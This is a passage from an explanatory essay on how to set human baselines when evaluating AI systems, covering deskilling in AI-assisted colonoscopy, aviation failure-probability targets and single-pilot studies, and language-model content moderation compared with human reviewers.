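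The Norwegian study tested doctors after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may therefore be temporary. This seems plausible because, within three months, doctors averaging 27.6 years' experience are more likely to become less attentive than to forget how to recognise an adenoma. In an earlier experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

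A Japanese centre put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients and found that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced kept improving. But every doctor could use both kinds of room, so the study had no unexposed group to show whether they would have improved more without AI.

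Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that in the same data doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the group with it, perhaps because the software drew their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small, that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. Their answer is reasonable, but the dispute shows why a baseline should record dangerous lesions separately.

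AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors. Sánchez concludes that existing evidence does not establish how large or lasting any harm from reliance is. A hospital therefore needs to measure its doctors' skill rather than assume it has declined or held up.

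### Pilots' manual flying

Aviation researchers have studied the question for longer, and their results suggest that some parts of a skill fade faster than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

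Physical skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had airline pilots fly a manual approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings and so get less practice, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. A test of unaided skill should therefore cover the parts of the task that automation has taken over. For a radiologist, that may be deciding where on a scan to look, which a test with pre-marked areas would not measure.

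Pilots who stop monitoring an automated system can fail to notice a problem in time to use whatever manual skill they have. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle to maintain their speed without realising that they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to fly and crashed at San Francisco. One crash can't show how common such lapses are.

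### One system with two verdicts

Suppose an AI system detects adenomas in 25% of patients, and an evaluator tests it with a non-inferiority margin of two points, treating the Polish figures as exact. The system fails if the baseline is doctors before they had AI, because it is 3.4 points worse, but passes if the baseline is the same doctors working without AI afterwards, because it is 2.6 points better.

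The actual Polish data give a similar result. A simple calculation that treats all patients as independent gives these 95% intervals for detection on days with AI:

| Comparator | Difference, in points | Verdict with a two-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors before AI | −7.5 to +1.4 | Inconclusive |
| Doctors on AI-free days afterwards | −1.5 to +7.5 | Non-inferior |

Budzyń and colleagues argue that this problem may affect the randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy. If doctors in the control group use AI on other patients, their unaided detection may already have fallen, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit. Such a fall probably doesn't explain all of the benefit. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors did better with AI than they had before they used it, although they had also gained about 11 months' experience by then.

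The fair baseline depends on why detection fell. If the AI caused the decline, the evaluator should use the old baseline, because otherwise the AI gets credit for outperforming doctors it made worse. If the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, the old baseline would penalise the AI for a change it did not cause. In either case, the newer figure is useful for planning, since it estimates the detection rate patients would get if the hospital switched the AI off now.

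### How repeated tests lower the standard

The standard can fall without any deskilling if evaluators compare each new AI with the one it replaces. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in 28% of patients, and the test allows the first AI to be up to two percentage points worse than the doctors and each later AI up to two points worse than its predecessor. The fifth AI could still pass with a detection rate of 18%, ten points below the doctors' rate.

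A loss of the full ten points is unlikely, because a system that is worse by the whole margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing each time. Systems with smaller losses are more likely to pass. If a trial is large enough to give an equally good system a 90% chance of passing, a system that is one point worse has a 37% chance. In a trial four times as large, that chance rises to 90%, because a larger trial can show more reliably that a one-point loss is within the margin. Five such replacements would add up to a five-point loss.

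Evaluators can prevent this by requiring every new system to come within two points of the original 28%, whatever it replaces. If the current system has improved on that baseline, they should also compare the new system with the current one, so that patients don't lose the improvement.

### Four ways to protect the baseline

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original baseline | Low | Patients and equipment change, so it gradually stops being relevant |
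| Test unaided performance regularly | Staff time | People may try harder in a test |
| Require a minimum amount of unaided work | Some patients lose the benefit of the AI | It may not be enough to prevent a decline |
| Keep a randomised group without AI | A whole group of patients loses the benefit | It becomes harder to maintain as AI becomes standard |

An original baseline stays usable for longer if the evaluator stores the cases as well as the scores. New systems and new doctors can then, for example, read the same mammograms. This doesn't work for colonoscopy, because a recording shows only the parts of the bowel the first doctor pointed the camera at.

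One doctor is unlikely to supply enough cases for regular testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from that doctor before the change and another 820 after it. The Polish study had about 40 per doctor in each period. A hospital can pool results across a department, but it may then miss one doctor's decline. For image reading, a test set with many known cancers is more practical, though doctors may read it differently than they read images at work.

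Unaided practice directly harms some patients. If AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points and a hospital does 1,000 of its 10,000 colonoscopies without it, doctors will miss adenomas in about 80 patients that they would have found with AI. Unaided practice may also fail to protect skill. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, far more than any likely quota, and their detection still fell.

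A randomised group working without AI gives the clearest comparison, provided the evaluator randomises doctors or hospitals. If the evaluator randomises patients, the same doctors may treat both groups, and their experience with AI can affect how they work without it. Even a well-designed group can't remain a valid baseline indefinitely, since eventually most new doctors will have trained with AI.

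Ong and colleagues, a group of clinicians and Lufthansa flight-safety specialists, make five recommendations that overlap with these remedies:

- Measure clinicians' performance without AI and set a minimum amount of unaided practice.
- Teach trainees to reason independently before giving them AI.
- Define what clinicians must know about AI, including its limits and biases.
- Train clinicians in simulations where the AI fails, and sometimes withdraw it at work without warning.
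- Make sure clinicians understand a system well enough to know when to override it or switch it off.

Measuring unaided performance and withdrawing the AI without warning would do most to keep the baseline current. Unannounced withdrawals make it less likely that people will prepare for the test, but a hospital should try them only where worse performance would not endanger patients. Training people without the AI protects future baselines, because a doctor who never learned a skill can't recover it with a refresher course. The other measures could make AI safer to use but would not measure how well people work without it.

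Some fields already maintain and test human skills routinely. Ong and colleagues note that airlines encourage pilots to fly manually when conditions are easy, that the European Union requires pilots to complete 48 hours of simulator training every three years, and that Britain's diabetic eye screening programme regularly tests its human graders. But their proposals rest mostly on the analogy with aviation, not on trials showing that such measures preserve doctors' skills.

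Most hospitals could sensibly keep the original baseline for acceptance decisions and test unaided performance every year. The best time for a randomised group is when a hospital first introduces an AI, because many doctors have not yet used it and its benefit is still uncertain.

### When losing a skill is acceptable

Not every skill is worth the expense of maintaining it. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* describes some deskilling as an inevitable part of making care cheaper and more efficient, as happened with electronic health records and clinical guidelines.

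Suppose AI raises doctors' adenoma detection rate from 28% to 36% but is unavailable 1% of the time, and their unaided rate falls to 22%. In 10,000 colonoscopies, they find adenomas in 792 more patients while the AI is working and in six fewer while it isn't. The loss of skill hardly matters here, especially as the hospital could postpone many of the 100 affected procedures.

A pilot can't postpone a landing, and a hospital can't postpone reading the brain scan of someone who may be having a stroke. People need to stay able to do such work without the AI unless an independent backup with enough capacity can take over immediately.

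People also need the skill if their job is to catch the AI's errors. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers and radiologists catch 40% of those misses, so 6% of cancers go undetected. If the radiologists become less skilled and catch only 20% of the misses, 8% go undetected. This harm occurs while the AI is working normally, so a backup system for outages would not prevent it.

Before letting staff lose a skill, a hospital should check that they would notice if the AI failed and could correct its errors without that skill. It should also check that the work could wait or that someone else could do it, and consider how long retraining would take. If nobody keeps the skill, evaluators will have no human baseline for later versions of the AI and will need another kind of criterion, as they do for systems that exceed human ability.

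## Aviation: absolute failure targets in place of human parity

Regulators of large aircraft limit how often a new system may fail, and the limit gets stricter as the possible consequences get worse. For a failure that could destroy the aircraft, the limit is about one per billion flight hours. Regulators seldom ask whether the system flies as well as a pilot, and airlines have no modern baseline for people flying alone.

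### How regulators arrived at one in a billion

Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, derives the figure in four steps:

1. In the 1970s there were roughly four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, from all causes.
2. About a tenth of them involved aircraft systems, which makes four per ten million hours.
3. New aircraft should be safer than old ones, so regulators set a goal of less than one accident per ten million hours for all systems together.
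4. A large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, such as losing every flight display in cloud. Dividing the goal equally among them gives 10⁻⁷ / 100, or 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

Regulators' own accounts start from a different number, one severe accident per million hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, traces the calculation to British work on Concorde in the 1960s, which assumed that rate. JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, an older text from the Joint Aviation Authorities in Europe, starts from the same rate. The other steps and the result are the same.

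If the starting number was four, regulators asked new systems to be four times as safe as existing ones, whereas a starting number of one meant only that systems should get no worse. The regulators' version is probably more accurate, because the FAA states that its values have not changed since Concorde, and statistics from the 1970s can't have produced them. The two versions may also be based on different counts, since one covers accidents in general and the other only severe ones.

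The failure target was derived from the accident record of aircraft flown by people. The calculation used only the tenth of accidents that regulators attributed to equipment, so the target does not measure how well pilots fly. Unlike a human baseline, it did not change as flying became safer and pilots came to rely on automation.

The last step is the least defensible. The JAA admits that it chose 100 failure conditions "arbitrarily". Regulators needed a number because otherwise nobody could say whether an aircraft met the overall goal until engineers had analysed every system on board. But an aircraft with 300 failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended risk.

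A limit of one failure per billion flight hours can also allow several disasters over the life of a fleet. Suppose an airliner type has a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A single failure condition at its limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that fleet. If 100 conditions were all at their limits, there would be about nine disasters on average. The FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and defends them by saying that the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

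Less serious failures may happen more often. The FAA sets these limits for large aircraft:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ (one in a thousand hours) |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) |
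| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

These limits are orders of magnitude, and the regulator may accept a calculated risk of catastrophe up to three times the limit. It is much less flexible about a second rule, that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A manufacturer generally can't satisfy this rule by calculating that the part almost never breaks.

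### Automatic landing

Automatic landing made probability central to certification. Earlier rules often specified what designers had to build, down to how to guard a chain sprocket. According to Vincent, the automatic landing systems of the early 1960s had so many connections and dependencies that such rules no longer worked, and nobody could tell by inspection whether the systems were safe. Regulators began to specify a level of safety instead, and designers had to show by analysis and tests that they had reached it.

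This level may have come from the record of pilots landing by hand, but that is less certain. The British target is usually given as one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, about a tenth of the rate then estimated for manual ones. If that is right, the criterion was human parity with a tenfold margin. But Vincent does not mention a manual baseline for landing, and his derivation for aircraft systems uses accidents from every phase of flight.

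A human baseline is feasible here because pilots make many landings and landings are easy to count. Choosing comparable landings is harder. The equipment was mainly for landing in fog, when a pilot without it would normally have had to wait or go to another airport. Comparing it with manual landings in clear weather sets a high standard, whereas manual landings in fog, which pilots were supposed to avoid, would have set a low one.

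Emergency autoland has a much weaker comparator, a pilot who can no longer fly. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes such systems, which are already in use on some aircraft. A passenger can activate the system with a button, or it engages automatically when it detects that the pilot is unable to fly. If everyone on board would otherwise die, a system that lands safely nine times in ten is a large improvement, even though no airline would accept that rate for ordinary landings.

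But the comparator changes if the system takes over from a healthy pilot. Suppose that in ten million flight hours, pilots flying alone become incapacitated ten times, and all ten aircraft would crash without help. The system saves nine of them. If it also takes over from a healthy pilot 100 times and crashes in a tenth of those cases, it causes ten crashes and does more harm than good. If the pilots manage to switch it off in 95 of those cases, the expected number of crashes falls to 0.5. These figures are invented, but they show why an emergency system needs two criteria. Its landings only have to be safer than having no pilot, but its unwanted activations need a separate, strict limit.

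### Why testing cannot prove the target

The fleet of 1,000 aircraft described above flies three million hours a year, so it would need a thousand years to accumulate the three billion failure-free hours that the rule of three requires. It could fly enough failure-free hours to support the limit for major failures in about five weeks, and the limit for hazardous failures in ten years. A relevant design change during that time could make the earlier hours poor evidence about the new version.

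The FAA notes that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because engineers can't determine every state the system could be in, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Certification therefore relies mostly on architecture, analysis and control of the development process, supported by tests.

The manufacturer begins by listing what each system does, how each function could fail and how bad the result would be. The severity of the result determines the maximum probability allowed for the failure. For serious failures, engineers then work backwards to find every combination of broken parts that could cause the failure, and calculate the probability of each combination from the parts' failure rates.

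A manufacturer can support a claim of one failure in a billion hours without observing a billion hours, by calculating the rate from the failure rates of individual components. Suppose a flight lasts an hour and two computers can each do the same job. Each fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that tests and service records can establish. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in ten billion hours, which is within the limit. But if one failure in 100 disables both computers at once, perhaps because they overheat together, the rate rises to about one in ten million hours, 100 times the limit.

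Engineers therefore spend most of their effort showing that failures are independent. If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic. They have to look for shared causes such as a fire, a leak, a maintenance error or a mistake in the specification.

They must also look for failures that nobody would notice. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a hidden fault has a 4-in-1,000 chance of being present, and a second failure that would be catastrophic in combination with it has a 2.5-in-10-million chance of occurring on each flight. The chance of both is one in a billion per flight. The design is still unacceptable because the chance that a hidden fault of this kind is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000. This limit is meant to prevent too many aircraft from flying one failure away from catastrophe.

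This arithmetic does not work for ordinary software, which does not wear out. Its errors are there from the start, and every copy has them. The JAA concedes that it isn't feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors that remain after development and testing. Regulators instead look at how the developer wrote and checked the software, and demand more rigour when an error would have worse consequences. So when a manufacturer states that a computerised system meets the one-in-a-billion target, the number mainly describes the hardware, while the claim about the software is that a careful process left few dangerous errors.

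### Components that learn from data

Machine learning is hard to fit into that process. Developers of conventional flight software write requirements, trace each part of the code to a requirement, and test whether the code meets it. A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image gets its behaviour from millions of parameters adjusted during training. Nobody can trace an individual parameter to a requirement, and the training images become part of the specification.

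Testing cannot fill the gap. Even a million independent test images without an error would be consistent with an error rate of three in a million, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. A network trained without images of runways half covered by snow may fail on every such runway, and a second copy of it would then fail on them too.

A manufacturer can reduce its dependence on the network by adding a conventional system that checks the network's output, for example against radio signals. Suppose the network is dangerously wrong on one approach in 10,000 and the checker misses one such error in 100,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in a billion approaches. If one in 1,000 of the network's errors also gets past the checker, the rate rises to one in ten million. The manufacturer again has to prove independence, but it no longer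 has to prove that the network is almost perfect.

Regulators have moved cautiously. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to control the quality of its data and training, a practice the agency calls learning assurance. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed proposals on trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked together since 2019 on a development process for aircraft products that use machine learning.

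The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes starting with low-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to riskier ones. It separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, which are much harder to certify because they may no longer match what the regulator approved. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, because an AI system, unlike a person, can't be held responsible for what it does. It is a tool that must meet requirements, and the people who design and use it remain responsible for it.

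That position rules out one form of human parity, licensing an AI because it passes a pilot's examination. An examiner who sees a candidate handle a few emergencies infers that she would cope with similar ones. This is reasonable for people, since someone who can handle an engine failure by day can usually handle one at night. There is no comparable reason to assume this of a neural network. The examination could still be useful for finding failures, but a pass would be weak evidence of safety.

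### EASA's study of one pilot alone in cruise

Aviation does use human comparisons when a change affects the crew. The usual criterion is an equivalent level of safety, meaning the new arrangement must be as safe as the one it replaces. Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot sleep during cruise on long flights while the other flew alone, so that airlines would need fewer pilots. EASA commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

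For *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), researchers first described how two pilots deal with more than 20 situations, including hazardous weather, a fuel leak, a fire and a sick passenger. They then asked what would change in each situation if one pilot were asleep. They drew on interviews, a survey, reviews of earlier research and two sets of simulator experiments.

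European rules already let one pilot fly alone for up to 45 minutes while the other takes a controlled rest. The proposal would extend this to between 120 and 150 minutes, and the resting pilot would need longer to catch up afterwards.

One experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator examined fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. In 80% of crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. This is weaker evidence for the proposal than it sounds, because the fire started after the resting pilot had woken and returned to the cockpit, so the experiment did not test a pilot facing a fire alone. It also had too few participants to establish equivalence.

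The other experiment used an Airbus A350 simulator to test solo pilots in normal flight and when something went wrong. Workload could become high after a complicated system failure, though it varied widely between crews. When a passenger fell ill, pilots who woke their colleague early had less to do than those who waited. One pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back. A single case can't show how often this would happen, but it does show that a second pilot can help catch errors.

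The researchers compared what the second pilot does with what procedures or equipment could do instead.

| Task | Two pilots at the controls | One pilot at the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the pilot is incapacitated | A colleague took 90 seconds on average in one simulation | No single instrument detects every kind of incapacitation |
| Checking decisions | A colleague can check and question each one | Software could check some predictable tasks, and the pilot must check the rest |
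| Taking over | The colleague is awake and informed | The colleague may be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking |
| Leaving the seat | The colleague takes the controls | The pilot must stay strapped in throughout |

Detecting pilot incapacitation is the only one of these tasks with a numerical human baseline, and that baseline is poor. The 90-second average comes from a simulation published in 1971, in which detection took between 30 seconds and four minutes. The equipment the researchers examined did not match that average. Eye-trackers can pick up drowsiness but may fail in bad light or when the pilot wears sunglasses. Software that looks for illogical commands has no commands to examine in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for long periods.

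Visits from cabin crew are a partial substitute. If someone looks in every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapses will wait seven and a half minutes on average to be found, five times as long as in the simulation. A visitor may also miss subtle confusion, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

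The researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for cross-checking that covers every decision. Nobody had measured how many errors a second pilot catches, so there was no figure for a machine to match. Tests of even a good checking system could have shown only that it caught some errors.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not show that the proposal is dangerous. They could not assess the equipment that might eventually fly because the manufacturers had not given them details of the systems in development. As in a non-inferiority trial, the missing evidence counted against the change, which is appropriate when the existing arrangement is already very safe.

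A defender of the proposal could rightly object that comparing one function at a time is, in principle, too strict, because an arrangement somewhat worse at cross-checking could still be safer overall if both pilots were better rested for the landing. However, the study could not determine whether longer rest periods would leave pilots less tired, and without figures for either effect nobody can weigh one against the other.

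EASA accepted the result but noted that it was based on current cockpit design. Its rulemaking will now focus on developing more advanced cockpit technology and using it in aircraft that still have two pilots. EASA will consider smaller crews only if data from normal flights in those aircraft show that the technology is beneficial. This order seems right, because engineers can test whether a monitoring system detects a drowsy pilot while a second pilot is still there to notice.

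Flying an airliner with one pilot from take-off to landing is a more distant prospect. If the pilot became incapacitated near the ground, there would be almost no time for anyone to react, so Rutten and colleagues conclude in their companion report that the aircraft would have to be able to fly itself. The pilot would then mainly monitor the automation and make decisions in unforeseen situations. Regulators already allow one pilot in some small jets, partly because fewer people would die in a crash. Airliners carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers, so the same crash risk per flight is harder to accept.

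### What failure targets leave out

An aircraft can meet every failure target and still depend on its pilots for safety. The targets cover equipment faults, and the calculations often assume that the crew will handle those faults. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a warning and can act on it without too much work, analysts may assume that the pilots will do so successfully.

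This assumption can leave out a large part of the risk. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and is catastrophic unless the crew responds correctly. If the analysis assumes crews always respond correctly, the fault adds nothing to the calculated risk. If crews actually fail one time in 1,000, the fault causes a catastrophe once every 100 million hours on average, ten times the permitted rate.

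Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter unwanted nose-down commands from the 737 MAX's flight-control software. In two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the crews faced several warnings at once and did not respond as Boeing had expected. A 2020 act of Congress led the FAA to put more emphasis on having manufacturers document how long pilots take to respond to failures.

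If an AI replaces the pilot, the manufacturer would need evidence that the AI can do everything the old analysis assumed the pilot would do, including in combinations of failures that nobody listed. A failure target does not help much with this, because the equipment may be working perfectly when the AI has to make a decision, such as whether to land on a short runway nearby or a long one beyond a thunderstorm.

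Comparing accident records does not fill the gap either, because they contain only the occasions when people failed. When a pilot notices a wrong altitude setting and corrects it, the flight lands normally and nothing enters the record. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* notes that crew performance and error are a significant factor in most accidents involving large aircraft, but this does not show that removing pilots would prevent most accidents.

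Pilot incapacitation provides the clearest estimate of how many accidents pilots prevent, because it is fairly obvious what would have happened without a second pilot. Rutten and colleagues cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989, which include 51 cases of incapacitation on scheduled airline flights. The other pilot recovered the aircraft safely in all 51. Over the same period, incapacitation on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

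The 51 cases suggest that second pilots prevented up to five airline crashes a year from this cause alone. The true number is probably lower, since some of the pilots might have recovered or managed a landing. Automation has also improved since the 1980s. The charter data may leave out pilots who fell ill and landed safely, which would make flying alone look deadlier than it was.

Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA attempted a broader estimate in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). They took an earlier finding that pilots deal with an equipment malfunction on about 20% of normal flights and applied it to 244 million flights over ten years. By this estimate, pilots managed a malfunction on about 49 million flights, or roughly 157,000 for each of the about 310 accidents attributable to human error.

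That ratio is a useful corrective to the accident record, but it does not count prevented accidents. Most malfunctions are minor, and many of those flights would have landed safely even if the crew had done nothing. If one in 100,000 would otherwise have crashed, pilots prevented about 490 accidents, which is more than the 310, but if the share was one in a million, they prevented only about 49. Nobody knows the share, so nobody can tell from these data whether pilots prevent more accidents than they cause.

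The decision to replace second pilots with a machine depends on how many of the accidents they prevent the machine would miss. A reliable total of the accidents they prevent would not be enough, because a machine might prevent many of the same ones. Regulators could measure part of this in simulators by planting mistakes and comparing how many a second pilot and a checking system catch, though they would need hundreds of mistakes to test each.

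EASA's plan to try new equipment in two-pilot cockpits could supply evidence more easily. Rutten and colleagues report a survey in which pilots noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. But even if the true rate is a tenth of that, a fleet flying three million hours a year would have about 600 cases a year in which investigators could check whether the equipment detected the problem before the colleague did. Sudden and complete incapacitation is much rarer. Rutten and colleagues put its probability at around one in a million for airline pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is a rate per flight hour, the same fleet would see about three cases a year, too few to show that the equipment is as reliable as the other pilot.

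## Content moderation: comparing with people when correct decisions are disputed

No later event settles whether a social network was right to remove a post as hate speech, whereas a biopsy can show that a radiologist missed a cancer, and a plane crash is an undisputed failure. The only reference standard is the platform's written policy, and the people who apply it often read it differently. An evaluator comparing an AI with human moderators must therefore decide whose reading counts as correct.

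### How often people agree

How often people agree on moderation decisions depends on the type of content. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators independently labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in a subset of safe posts but disagreed on 163 in a subset of moderated ones. Most disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats.

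In *HateModerate* (2023), annotators checking examples against hate-speech guidelines agreed on about 90% of the hateful examples and 91% of the others. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.52 for the hateful examples and 0.81 for the others, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Written rules reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic Facebook posts about the Palestine-Israel conflict, first by Facebook's rules and then by their own opinion. Their agreement, on the same kind of scale, was 0.52 when they applied the rules and 0.37 when they used their own opinion.

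Trained staff probably agree more often. For *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), two researchers rechecked labels from a platform's policy raters. They agreed with 90% of the hate-speech labels, disagreed with 2% and thought the other 8% lacked context. But the researchers were not trained raters, and most people in the other studies were research annotators, not moderators working at their usual pace.

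### Scoring an AI against its comparator's labels

Suppose moderators label 1,000 posts and get 50 wrong. If an evaluator uses their labels as the answer key, an AI that judges every post correctly scores 95%, while one that copies every label, including the 50 wrong ones, scores 100%.

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* estimates how much raters' errors can lower a language model's measured performance. Moderation studies usually report precision, the share of flagged posts that violate the policy, and recall, also called sensitivity. About 8% of the comments that the raters had cleared may have broken a rule, so even a perfect model might have a measured precision of only 92%.

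A better method is to score the moderators and the AI against the same independent labels. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this with a "golden set" of posts labelled by its policy experts. The experts should label each post before seeing the moderators' or the AI's answers. Even then, the test measures how well the moderators and the AI follow Pinterest's policy, not whether the policy is right.

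Dropping the disputed posts would make the test easier but much less useful. In *LionGuard* (2024), crowdsourced labellers were unanimous on whether a text was harmful only 52.9% of the time. Language models matched the labellers more than 90% of the time, but only on texts where the labellers were unanimous and the models were too. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, warns that treating disputed cases like straightforward ones can hide a model's weaknesses.

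For disputed posts, an evaluator can compare each moderator's decisions with the majority decision of the others, then compare the AI's decisions with the same majorities. If moderators match the majority 80% of the time and the AI matches it 79% of the time, the AI's decisions under the policy are about as typical as theirs, though the majority may still be wrong.

### Language models against human moderators

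One detailed comparison comes from Zefr, which sells brand-safety services to advertisers. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with human reviewers on 1,500 social media videos. The task was to identify drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The table shows results for the human reviewers and three of the models. F1 combines precision and recall in one score.

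| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash found as many of the risky videos as people did, at about a seventeenth of the cost. But the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 23% of the safe videos, compared with about 2% for people. More than half the test videos were risky, so these false flags looked like a smaller problem than they would on a normal feed, where a larger share of videos is safe.

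The human score is probably too high. A senior colleague calculated it by checking a sample of the reviewers' labels, and those labels also served as the answer key for the models. If a reviewer mislabeled a video outside that sample, a model that labeled it correctly would have been marked wrong.

The models did worse in languages other than English. All six flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer". But all six correctly flagged a video about a fictional serial killer that a reviewer had passed. Newer models have replaced these six, so the examples are more useful than the scores.

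The academic study *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.1, on a harder task, moderating hate speech in tweets. It found that full automation would either remove large amounts of harmless content or miss a substantial share of hate speech in every language tested. The researchers did not train GPT-5.1 for the task, and it achieved high recall only with very low precision.

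Software was more useful for deciding what people should read first. The researchers simulated a system in which moderators reviewed the tweets that software ranked as most hateful and most likely to spread. About 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce exposure to hate speech in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. A platform that gave both languages the same AI and number of moderators would protect German-language users much better than Arabic-language users.

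### Why equal accuracy gives unequal results

Human moderators mostly see posts that users or software have flagged, whereas an AI can scan every post. Suppose both have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and each judges a million posts. In the moderators' queue, 30% of posts violate the policy, compared with 0.1% of all posts.

| | Violating posts | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Share of removals that are correct |
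|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators, flagged posts | 300,000 | 285,000 | 7,000 | 98% |
| AI, all posts | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

The AI matches people on both measures, yet more than nine in ten of its removals are wrong. For 98% of its removals to be correct, as the moderators' are, it would need a specificity of about 99.998%. It could plausibly reach that, because most ordinary posts are much easier to clear than flagged ones, but a test on flagged posts can't show whether it does.

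In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest uses language models to estimate how much violating content people see. They calculate that if 0.1% of content violates a policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Pinterest reports that the models label content with quality comparable to human-only review, at less than a tenth of the cost.

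The best system also depends on the mix of posts and the relative harm of the two errors. *Safety-Flag* (2026) calculates the expected cost of a moderator as:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of posts that are harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the share of harmful posts that get through, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B did best when both errors counted equally, but the smaller OLMo-2-7B did better when no more than 5% of posts were harmful. A finding of parity is therefore valid only for a stated mix of posts and a stated λ.

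### Meta's claims about replacing reviewers

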